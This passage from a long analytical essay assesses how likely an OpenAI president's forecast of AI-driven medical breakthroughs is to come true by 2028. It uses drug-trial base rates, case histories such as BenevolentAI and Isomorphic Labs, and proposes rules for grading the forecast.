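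The first real test was BEN-2293, a skin treatment for eczema. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D* describes a Phase 2a trial in which 91 adults used either BEN-2293 or a placebo for 28 days. The drug was safe, which was the primary endpoint, but it relieved itching and inflammation no better than the placebo. BenevolentAI (2023) announced the safety result first, then conceded the failure and pointed to a benefit in patients whose eczema covered more than a fifth of their skin. That benefit could be real or due to luck, because checking enough subgroups will usually turn up one that did well.

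BenevolentAI dropped the drug and laid off many of its staff. Investors had once valued the company at more than £1 billion, but its value had fallen to about €99 million by the time its co-founder Ken Mulvany returned to run it, according to pharmaphorum's *Mulvany hits the reset button at BenevolentAI*. It left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025. A second drug, for ulcerative colitis, has had encouraging early results.

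One failed drug cannot show whether BenevolentAI's drugs are more likely to succeed than other companies'. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the chance that a candidate entering Phase 1 will win approval at 9 to 14 per cent. If AI doubled that chance from 12 per cent to 24, researchers would need to follow about 70 drugs from their first trial to their final outcome to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. No AI company has had nearly that many. Recursion once aimed for 100 clinical candidates in its first ten years, which would have been enough, but Endpoints News counted four in 2023.

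### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Isomorphic Labs should be one of the best tests of whether newer AI can do more. It grew out of DeepMind in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also runs Google DeepMind. The company has partnerships with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson.

At Davos in January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year" and called that "the plan", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). In July, Colin Murdoch, then president of Isomorphic Labs, told Fortune (2025) that the company was preparing for human trials. None had begun by the end of the year. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave a new date, the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

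In May he said that he had misspoken in 2025 and had meant preclinical work, which had started, according to Quartz (2026). That may be true, but he had said "clinical trials", Murdoch was still talking about human trials six months later, and the explanation came after the deadline had passed.

The second deadline now looks doubtful too. On 2 November, two days before Brockman spoke in Napa, Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company's drugs were still in preclinical stages and described it as being in its "first innings". *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026) also quotes an article he wrote in September, which said "Our hypothesis has been proven." Laboratory data could support that claim if the hypothesis was that AI can design promising molecules quickly, but nobody can know yet whether those molecules will help patients, because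 no patient has taken one.

Isomorphic then raised $5 billion. Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated trial date but said the company was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026). The company's announcement mentions positive preclinical results "setting the stage for clinical entry" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) points out that the company did not release the data or name the drug it will test first. Because of the FDA's 30-day wait, an American trial could begin in 2026 only if Isomorphic had applied by 1 December.

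A delay of a year or two is common in drug development and doesn't mean the molecules are bad. But the start of a first trial is one of the easier clinical milestones to predict, because it doesn't depend on how patients respond. If Isomorphic, well funded and led by Hassabis, could not predict it 11 months ahead, outsiders have reason to be cautious about anyone's dates for results.

### Vaccines in 48 hours and the end of disease

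On 21 January 2025 Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software company Oracle, joined Sam Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Without giving a year, he described a future in which a blood test finds a cancer early, a laboratory reads its genes, and robots make an mRNA vaccine for that one patient "in about 48 hours".

Personal cancer vaccines are promising. In a trial of 157 people with melanoma, patients who received one from Moderna and Merck along with a standard drug were 44 per cent less likely to relapse or die than those who had the drug alone. But each vaccine took about six weeks to make. AI could shorten the step where software chooses which mutations to target, though that step is already quick. A standard contamination check takes 14 days because technicians must wait to see whether anything grows. Faster checks exist,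 and someone may eventually cut the whole process to two days. Ellison set no deadline for his prediction, so even a long delay wouldn't prove it wrong.

Hassabis did give a rough time frame. In April 2025 he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that AI might one day help cure all disease. Asked whether he meant the end of disease, he replied that it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". That suggests about 2035, but he qualified it with "maybe", "or so" and "within reach". If diseases remained in 2035, a strict judge could call the forecast false, though Hassabis could reasonably answer that he had only called their end possible.

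Dario Amodei was more careful in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to 10 years. The essay lists checkable results, including a fall of at least 95 per cent in cancer deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. It also discusses what could delay progress, such as scarce data, slow experiments and the rules for clinical trials.

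Amodei's forecast is hard to test because its starting date is not fixed. His five to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he meant, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought it could come as early as 2026, which would end the period between 2031 and 2036. Those years match the dates he gave this September for curing most diseases, so he has not pushed his forecast back. But if deaths from cancer are still high in 2036, he could say that powerful AI arrived later than he had hoped.

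Amodei's forecast can be checked a little before then. It implies roughly ten years of ordinary progress every year. The FDA approves about 50 new medicines in a typical year, so at ten times the pace it would approve about 500, or perhaps fewer but much better ones. Approvals would lag years behind any speedup in the laboratory, so laboratory discoveries should come first. A lack of them by 2028 would be a bad sign for both his forecast and Brockman's.

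### What DeepMind delivered

The clearest success was in predicting the structures of proteins. Since 1994 researchers have held a competition every two years to test prediction programs on proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. Progress was slow for much of that time, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures about as accurately as many laboratory methods could measure them.

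In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put AlphaFold's predictions of about 350,000 protein structures online, including those of nearly every human protein, and said they would expand the database to more than 100 million in the coming months. It took a year, but they published over 200 million. Millions of researchers have since used the database. Matthew Higgins and his colleagues at the University of Oxford, for instance, used AlphaFold to help work out the shape of a malaria protein they wanted to target with a vaccine, because measurements alone had left parts of it unclear.

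DeepMind promised biologists a tool rather than a cure, and it could check whether the tool worked without waiting for patients to recover. IBM's promise about 13 cancers and Exscientia's about a second molecule could also be checked that way. In all three cases, the developers controlled most of what had to happen. Promises that depended on how people's bodies would respond have done much worse. That record is a reason for caution about the middle and strong readings of Brockman's forecast, but less so about the weak one.

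### Why the others went wrong

The most expensive mistakes were about biology. BEN-2293 blocks three related proteins that BenevolentAI expected to be important in both the itching and inflammation of eczema. The trial suggests that blocking them, at least with this drug, does too little. Similarly, Verge Genomics used AI to find VRG50635, a drug for motor neurone disease, but *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug did not get past an early trial. A program can design an excellent molecule for the wrong target. After his own company's setbacks, Hopkins concluded that better molecules were not enough and that Exscientia also needed "better translational models", meaning laboratory tests that more reliably predict what will happen in patients.

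Much of the difference between AlphaFold and Watson came from their data. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures in a common format, while Watson had a few hundred invented patients for each cancer. Even real hospital records are a poor substitute for data like AlphaFold's, because they show how patients did on the treatment they received but not how they would have done on another. Nobody has a comparable number of clean examples of how a new kind of drug affects a human disease, and collecting them would require a great many trials.

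Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually cut five years from drug discovery but cannot bypass safety trials in people, according to Fortune (2026). Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years, so saving five would still leave a process several times longer than the 12 to 18 months in Brockman's forecast.

Some projects also stopped for lack of money. *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) argues that the delays may have little to do with the technology's limits, and describes companies struggling to raise funds in what is now an $18 billion industry. This is a fair defence of the software but a weaker one of a forecast, because anyone who promises a medicine by a certain date is also predicting that somebody will pay for it.

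Vague wording has made it hard to show that these promises failed. Ellison set no deadline, so he can't be late, and refuting BenevolentAI's claim of a "higher probability" would take dozens of drugs. Executives rarely suffer for promises like these, so they have little reason to make more precise ones.

### Do the old failures still matter?

Most earlier promises were less specific about time than Brockman's forecast, so sceptics who infer from them that he will be wrong as well have no long list of missed 18-month deadlines for cures to cite. Thubron complained in TechSpot about years of 12-to-18-month promises but gave no example, and the best-known promises do not fit that description. Hassabis and Amodei were talking about the 2030s, and Ellison gave no date. The futurist Peter Diamandis, another optimist in Thubron's article, looks to 2030 and beyond. Isomorphic did set itself deadlines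 of less than a year, but only for starting a trial.

The failed drugs are also weaker evidence than they look. Endpoints News described DSP-1181, EXS-21546 and BEN-2293 as a "0-for-3 start". If AI made no difference and drugs succeed at Wellcome's rate of 9 to 14 per cent, the chance that all three would fail is between 64 and 75 per cent. If AI had doubled the success rate, the chance would still be between 37 and 55 per cent. Three failures are therefore only about one and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate. They are strong evidence against the view that AI had made success almost certain, because with a success rate of 90 per cent, the chance of three failures in a row would be one in a thousand.

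Timing also makes the early record look worse. A drug can fail a year or two after its first trial starts, but usually needs at least six years to succeed. Among drugs that entered trials in 2020, most of the failures have already happened, and most of any approvals are still to come. Bilodeau notes that AI drugs have so far done better than others in Phase 1, though the advantage may not last. That pattern would make sense if AI is better at designing a tolerable molecule than at choosing the right target.

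The usual reply to sceptics is that the models of 2026 are fundamentally different from earlier ones. Brockman relies on this argument, and drug design offers some evidence for it. Isomorphic Labs reported in February that its design engine, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test. On the molecules and proteins least like its training data, IsoDDE placed the molecule correctly about half the time, compared with a quarter for AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. Exscientia, now part of Recursion, had already found one of its later cancer drugs after testing just 136 compounds, where chemists often test thousands.

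People have argued before that a new AI system could do things earlier ones could not. That was true of Exscientia's software in 2020, and Watson was new in 2011. But people who expect a new system to succeed will not always be wrong. A biologist who had watched 25 years of slow progress in predicting protein structures would have had good reason to doubt DeepMind in 2019, but would have been proved wrong within a year.

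A better test is whether a 2026 model would have prevented each of the earlier failures. It very probably would have prevented some of Watson's. A general model can read untidy medical notes and has learned from far more than a few hundred invented cases, and in Nairobi one helped clinical officers make better decisions. For EXS-21546, better predictions might have shown sooner that the safe dose was too low, which would have saved money but not produced a medicine. For BEN-2293, the newer models would probably have made little difference. A better-fitting molecule would still have blocked the same proteins, and no paper available in 2020 showed whether blocking them would help patients, because nobody had yet run the trial.

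Isomorphic's record weakens the optimists' case. It has a model that beats AlphaFold 3 by a wide margin, more than 20 drug programmes and $7.7 billion from investors, but it has still not announced a first trial. However, drugs designed by 2026 models have not had time to fail in patients, so sceptics cannot cite such failures as evidence.

The past failures are therefore most relevant to new medicines, where the slow and uncertain part comes after the software's part is done. They are much less relevant to laboratory discoveries, where AI developers have kept several of their promises. Diagnosis and the use of existing treatments fall in between. The new models have fixed much of what was wrong with Watson, but OpenAI has yet to show in a fair comparison that patients are better off, which IBM never did.

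## Estimating the chance that the forecast comes true

Brockman's forecast will almost certainly come true on the weak reading, probably come true on the middle one and almost certainly fail on the strong one. The table's estimates, as of early December 2026, are judgements, but past success rates narrow them a good deal.

| Reading | AI from any developer | OpenAI's models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: an important laboratory result | 95% | 70% |
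| Middle: a proven benefit to patients | 60% | 20% |
| Strong: a new cure | 1% | Well under 1% |

Most of the 60 per cent comes from software that helps doctors notice or treat illness. Researchers can test this software much faster than new medicines, which account for the rest.

### How often medicines succeed

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives base rates calculated from 10,954 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023, each consisting of one drug for one disease. Of the programmes that finished each stage, 47.3 per cent got through Phase 1, 28.0 per cent through Phase 2, 55.0 per cent through Phase 3 and 91.8 per cent through the regulators' review. Multiplying the four rates gives a 6.7 per cent chance that a programme entering Phase 1 will end in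 approval.

The same kind of analysis gave 10.4 per cent in 2014, and the figure has fallen in every update since. Part of the fall may be for a good reason, since companies increasingly look for early signs of benefit in Phase 1 and stop weak drugs there, which saves the cost of a larger trial. The figure also varies by disease, from 19.1 per cent for blood disorders and 17.0 per cent for skin diseases down to 4.7 per cent for cancer and 4.5 per cent for diseases of the lungs and airways. Rentosertib and GB-0895 are both in the last group.

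In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) compared the number of drugs that entered Phase 1 with the number that won a first approval, and found a higher average success rate of about 14 per cent. Much of the gap comes from counting drugs instead of counting a separate programme for each disease. If a drug fails against four diseases and wins approval for a fifth, Chancellor records one success in five programmes, while Schuhmacher and colleagues record one successful drug.

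### Whether AI-discovered molecules do better

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to answer that question. Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Their main finding was a Phase 1 success rate of 80 to 90 per cent. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds behind that figure passed Phase 1, and that four of ten passed Phase 2.

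In a newer comparison limited to small drug companies, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) puts the Phase 1 success rate of AI-enabled programmes at 75 per cent over the latest three years, well above the rate at similar companies without AI.

| Stage | All drugs, 2014–23 | AI-discovered drugs, to 2023 | AI-enabled programmes at small companies, latest three years |
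|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 75% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 4 of 10 (40%) | About the same as at similar companies |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | Too few to count | Too few to count |

These samples are very small. With 21 successes in 24, the true Phase 1 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 per cent. With 4 successes in 10, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, which is consistent with AI making drugs either much better or worse.

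The drugs in the samples may also have been easier to develop than average. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Andreas Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Jayatunga and colleagues also counted old medicines that AI had matched to new diseases, which had usually passed a safety trial already. A start-up with only one or two drugs may be slower to abandon them after Phase 1 than a large company with fifty. Roland's comparison accounts for this by matching companies of similar size, but it doesn't account for the choice of easier targets.

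AI probably helps with Phase 1, because two analyses found a large advantage there. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the gap between the phases that AI has become good at designing molecules but has shown little sign yet of choosing better targets.

If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate to 75 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent. That would be worth billions to the drug industry, but it would make almost no difference by May 2028, because the medicines that could produce a late-stage result by then passed Phase 1 long ago.

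### A calculation for the late-stage medicines

Three medicines with some claim to AI origins are in Phase 3 trials that have yet to report: zovegalisib, GB-0895 and rentosertib. To satisfy the middle reading, a medicine's trial has to report in time and succeed, and AI's share in the medicine has to be large enough. Multiplying the three chances gives a figure for each medicine. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

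1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances for the three medicines. The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent, so that one medicine's failure makes the others no more likely to fail.

| Medicine | Reports by 4 May 2028 | Succeeds | Good result in time | AI's share is enough | Satisfies the middle reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zovegalisib, breast cancer | 40% | 55% | 22% | 15% | 3.3% |
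| GB-0895, asthma | 3% | 55% | 1.7% | 35% | 0.6% |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | 1% | 55% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| At least one | | | 24% | | 4% |

The 55 per cent is Chancellor's Phase 3 rate, and it is probably too high for rentosertib, which is supported by only a small Phase 2a trial. The dates and AI's share are rough guesses based on what the companies have published.

The three outcomes are not quite independent, since a shortage of trial staff or a new FDA rule could delay all three medicines together. But even if the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the chance of a good result in time would fall only to 22 per cent, the figure for zovegalisib alone. The guess about zovegalisib's AI share matters much more. If Relay showed that a trained model had proposed an essential part of the molecule, the 4 per cent estimate would rise to about 23 per cent.

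Phase 2 trials can satisfy the middle reading too, provided they compare patients fairly and measure an outcome that qualifies under the rules. Most don't; rentosertib's trial, for example, was too short. Suppose four controlled Phase 2 trials of medicines with a large AI share report results by May 2028, each has the usual 28 per cent chance of success, and one success in five meets the rules. Each trial then has a 5.6 per cent chance of satisfying the reading, and the chance that at least one does is 21 per cent. Adding the Phase 3 medicines brings the total to about 24 per cent.

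### The 18 months before the forecast

A forecast that would have come true in almost any recent period gives little information about the future. We can check for this by applying the three readings of Brockman's forecast to the 18 months before he made it, from early May 2025 to early November 2026.

The weak reading came true in that period, probably several times. The rentosertib results appeared in June 2025, and a panel of lung specialists would very likely have ranked them among the year's most important. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences published their redesigned stem-cell proteins two months later. The molecular machine that Claude found, which Mion reported in September 2026, might also have qualified if laboratory tests had confirmed what it does. A yes in May 2028 would mean only that progress had continued, which is why the estimate is as high as 95 per cent.

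The weak reading is less likely to come true if only OpenAI's work counts. The Retro proteins would probably have satisfied a panel, but the GPT-6 binders probably won't. OpenAI still has 17 months and many partners, though those partners may keep their findings private.

The middle reading came close to being met. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reported in June 2026 that zasocitinib had beaten its rival directly, and nobody doubts that patients benefit from it. The drug falls short only on how much AI contributed to it. If the judges accepted physics-based simulation as AI, the middle reading would have come true before Brockman made his forecast. Among tools for doctors, the trial in Nairobi found no clear benefit to patients. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, reported in January 2026, 12 per cent fewer cancers appeared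 between screenings in the AI group, but chance could explain the difference.

Two slightly older trials would probably have passed. In 2024 Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues in Taiwan reported a randomised trial of about 16,000 hospital patients in which software read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of the group with warnings had died, against 4.3 per cent of the other group. In March 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported that a therapy chatbot they had built reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in a trial of 210 adults.

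Two such results in the three years before the forecast average one every 18 months. If they arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the forecast window is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent. A strict judge might reject one of them, since the therapy trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list and the Taiwan result was barely statistically significant. That would halve the average and lower the chance to 39 per cent. But there may well be other qualifying trials, and researchers are running more trials every year. About 50 per cent seems fair for tools of this kind. Combining that with the 24 per cent for medicines gives 62 per cent, which the opening table rounds to 60.

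The middle reading is therefore most likely to come true through a program that reads scans or heart traces, which may have little to do with the models that gave Brockman his confidence. Neither of the two earlier trials used an OpenAI model. Researchers now build many of their tools on general models, so a quarter of future successes might use one from OpenAI. That would put the chance of the middle reading coming true with an OpenAI model at about 15 per cent.

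The strong reading did not come true in those 18 months, or in any earlier period. First cures for diseases are rare, even counting those made without AI. If medicine produced one a year that met the rules, there would be one or two in the forecast window. AI has supplied the target, the molecule or the idea for perhaps one in a hundred of the treatments far enough along to qualify, so the chance that the strong reading comes true is around 1 per cent.

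### From mathematics to medicine

Brockman argues that the models of 2026 are a break from the past, on which base rates depend. In the interview that 张 summarised, the host asked whether solving the Navier–Stokes problem would help to cure cancer or would mostly help OpenAI to recruit researchers who love such problems. Brockman replied that the proof mattered most as a sign of what the models could now do. According to EconoTimes, Altman made the same connection in October, saying he expected similar methods to generate knowledge in biology, materials science and energy.

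The argument is right that the models' reasoning has improved enormously. But unlike a mathematical problem, which comes with everything needed to solve it, the success of a new medicine often depends on facts that nobody has measured yet, as it did with BenevolentAI's eczema drug.

In February, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) noted that ideas in mathematics and physics can often be tested without touching the physical world, then added, "Biology is different. Progress runs through the lab".

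A model can learn from its mistakes much more often in mathematics than in laboratory or clinical research. When working on a proof, it can try an idea, find the error and try again many times in a day. In Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, GPT-5 needed three rounds of experiments over two months to beat the previous best method. At that pace, it could complete about 27 rounds in 18 months. Clinical trials take much longer. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025. A year of follow-up brings the total to about 28 months, so a typical Phase 3 trial that began on the day Brockman spoke would not finish by the deadline.

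Success in mathematics is therefore decent evidence for the weak reading but poor evidence for the strong one. It is also relevant to diagnosis and to finding new uses for old drugs, where many of the facts are already known and the difficulty is putting them together.

### Could AI make trials faster?

Brockman's defenders can reply that AI will also speed up testing. Laboratory testing is the easiest to speed up. OpenAI argues that much of biology is limited by how many times scientists can repeat an experiment, and that robots working with a model can remove this limit. The Ginkgo experiment supports this, at least for one protein.

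Enrolment is the part of a clinical trial that AI could shorten most. Many eligible patients never hear that a trial exists, and software can search hospital records for suitable patients in minutes. If AI halved the average enrolment time, a trial with a year of follow-up would take about 20 months instead of 28, which is still too long for Brockman's deadline. A trial that follows each patient for 12 weeks would take about 11 months instead of 19, which is short enough. So faster enrolment could help with infections, skin diseases or blood pressure by May 2028, but it would do little for Alzheimer's.

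A trial of a much better medicine would also be shorter, because it would need fewer patients. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the medicine's effect compared with the natural variation between patients, so doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter. This is perhaps the best reason to think that AI could shorten clinical development by years, because it requires no change in the rules or in how hospitals work. But AI would have to find medicines with unusually large effects, and there is no sign of that in the Phase 2 results so far.

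Some enthusiasts hope to replace trial patients with simulations. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, said in an interview with OpenAI that trials that now take five to 10 years might one day take five to 10 days, because AI would run them on a digital copy of each patient. But he added that all the world's computing power would not be enough to simulate biology today. Regulators are also a long way from accepting such evidence. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* asks whether, by the end of 2035, the agency will accept even a request to begin human trials based on computer evidence alone.

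So far, drug development as a whole has slowed. Applied Clinical Trials reports that it took 10 years from start to finish in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Most of that work began before today's models existed, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI could do with a trial that starts in 2027, but they do show how much would have to change in a short time.

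Drug companies could also save time by providing less evidence that their drugs work. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that they will probably push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional trial of effectiveness. That might speed up approvals, but it wouldn't make the forecast more likely to come true under the middle reading, which still requires a fair comparison.

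### What Brockman knows, and what he gains

Brockman has inside knowledge, so his confidence is some evidence that good news is coming. How strong that evidence is depends on whether he would have spoken differently if OpenAI had nothing. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that he would make a forecast like this if OpenAI were on course to show a benefit to patients, and a 60 per cent chance if it were not. Given his forecast, the odds of that benefit rise by half, which takes the chance from 15 per cent to about 21 per cent. The 20 per cent in the table comes from this calculation.

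Given Brockman's commercial interest, six in ten may even be too low. If he would have made the forecast whether or not breakthroughs were coming, it should not change the estimate at all. The forecast would be more informative if he had risked embarrassment within 18 months, for example by naming a disease and a partner.

Departures from OpenAI are similarly mixed evidence. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, reports that Wang, a researcher at the company, was in talks in July to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery business that had no name and no product. Wang has seen the technology from the inside and presumably believes in it, and giving up a job at OpenAI is stronger evidence of belief than a remark on a stage. But investors were discussing a valuation of $2 billion before the business had made a molecule, so he could make a lot of money even if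 it never helps a patient.

### What forecasting sites have said

Prediction markets let people bet on questions like these, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the chance. On Manifold, which uses play money, *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* stood at 30 per cent in January 2025 and 9 per cent by mid-December. Even 9 per cent was too high with two weeks to go, since the FDA would have needed to be close to a decision on a suitable drug. Only a few dozen people had bet, and they had little reason to correct a bad price. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA had still not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026.

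A Manifold market on whether the FDA will approve, before 2030, a cure that AI developed "for a previously incurable major illness" comes closer to the strong reading. In January 2025 it stood at 53 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 1 per cent in the table, even though the market allows 20 months more. One trader called the figure far too high, because trials take so long that somebody would need to have found the molecule already. Another replied that somebody probably had, since companies have used AI in drug discovery for years. That reply is weakened by the fact that none of the AI-derived medicines now in late trials is a cure.

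These prices are nearly a year old or older, so they don't reflect GPT-6 or the mathematical results of 2026. Professional forecasters have tended to ask about events expected sooner. From February to May 2026, Good Judgment Open (2026) ran a question for the drug company Roche about first trial applications from Absci, Insilico Medicine, Isomorphic Labs and Recursion. In May, Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) was optimistic about a first approval but not very specific about the date.

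Zasocitinib could provide that approval by mid-March 2027. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that 92 per cent of programmes "eventually" reach the market once the company has applied, including some that get there only at the second attempt. Takeda would have more than a year after March to fix a problem and reapply, so the chance of approval by May 2028 is probably about 90 per cent.

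Whether zasocitinib would count as an AI drug depends on the forecasting question. The Manifold market for 2025 required only that non-human agents had done a significant part of the design, and a trader could argue that simulations qualify. Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, which runs to the end of 2030, requires AI to have proposed the molecule's structure. Based on the published evidence, zasocitinib would not meet that requirement.

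## Reaching a verdict in 2028

The judges should settle the rules now, review progress in November 2027, search for results in May 2028, grade what they find, and publish a separate verdict on each reading of the forecast that August. The rules need care because people who graded earlier predictions often disagreed when the wording was vague.

### What earlier graders found

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made many predictions about 2009. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade 172 of them in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). They could call each prediction true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say that they couldn't decide. The results depended heavily on who did the grading:

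| Grader | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, on ten predictions chosen at random | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 30% | 57% |
| Kurzweil, in two counts of his own | 102 of 108, or 127 of 147 | 6 of 108, or 20 of 147 |

Some of the gap may come from how people divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks although the roads had hardly changed. Brockman's "biology, health, and curing of diseases" could be split in the same way, and a success in biology would then make up for a failure to cure anything. The judges should therefore not average their three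 verdicts.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. The volunteers were unanimous on only five, all false predictions about virtual reality. They disagreed most about a claim that computing would be "everywhere", so that a student without a computer would rarely have a problem. Each volunteer had to decide how common computing must be to count as "everywhere", just as each reader of Brockman's forecast has to decide what counts as "significant".

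Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and he describes the study in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files, covering roughly a third of the writers' non-fiction, and graded the predictions it found. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on.

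| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without the ambiguous ones | Share right, out of all | Difficult ones right, without the ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers had done reasonably well as a group. He left ambiguous predictions out of his percentages, which is defensible, but counting them as misses lowers Asimov's score by nine points. Accounting for difficulty makes a bigger difference, because Heinlein's overall score is not far below the others, yet he got only one difficult prediction right. The estimated chances can serve as a measure of difficulty for Brockman's forecast.

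Arb also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet entry they persuaded it to change. One reader questioned the grade for Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked it correct, apparently because of autopilots. It changed the grade to ambiguous and paid the reader, who still thought the prediction was simply wrong. The judges could likewise publish draft grades in June 2028 and pay for corrections.

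### Fixing the rules and taking stock

The judges should publish the three questions, the rules and the names of the specialist panel by the end of December 2026, in a public archive that records the date. They should also send this material to OpenAI and ask whether it is fair to Brockman. If he objects now, the judges can still change the wording without favouring one side, which they could not do in 2028.

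The forecasting site Metaculus compares a question's rules to a legal contract, because forecasters who understand them differently cannot be scored fairly. Instead of yes or no, it can close a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or as "Annulled" if an assumption behind the question turned out to be false. The middle question would be ambiguous if the only qualifying trial were under investigation for invented data. The weak question should be annulled if the panel never met. But if the judges find no qualifying result, the answer is no.

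Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* recommends naming fallback sources, which would help if a trial registry closed before May 2028. It also warns against a headline that is broader or narrower than the rules. A yes on the weak reading should therefore appear under a headline such as "AI contributed to an important laboratory result", because "OpenAI president was right about cures" would go far beyond that reading.

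On 4 November 2027 the judges should give a provisional grade to every medicine and tool they are following. They should also save copies of the registry entries and company web pages, because companies sometimes change a trial's endpoint or quietly remove a drug from their website. The judges can answer yes to a question early if a result has already satisfied it, but they should not answer no until the deadline.

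An early count can also change as more data arrive. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the first year of their own scenario of very fast AI progress. In February they estimated that progress on the measures they had predicted was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. The estimate also depended on the method, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent in February.

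One of Lifland and Kokotajlo's measures was the length of coding task that AI can complete. It was growing at 66 per cent of the pace on their original graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of their actual model, it was growing at 104 per cent of the predicted pace. They disclosed both figures, so readers can judge for themselves. If Brockman's judges find a mistake in their own rules, they should likewise disclose the results before and after correcting it.

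### The search in May 2028

Trial registries have no standard field for whether a company used AI, so the judges will need to search several sources. They can search ClinicalTrials.gov and the World Health Organization's portal, which gathers entries from national registries, for trials that mention AI or machine learning. They can then check how each product on the FDA's lists of new medicines, new uses and AI-enabled devices began. Finally, they should search journals, preprint sites and company announcements for laboratory results and any trials they have missed.

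An empty results page in a registry doesn't mean a trial failed. American law generally gives organisers a year to post results after they finish collecting the main data, so results from a trial that ended in January 2028 might not appear until January 2029. The judges should write to the organisers of any trial that could change a verdict.

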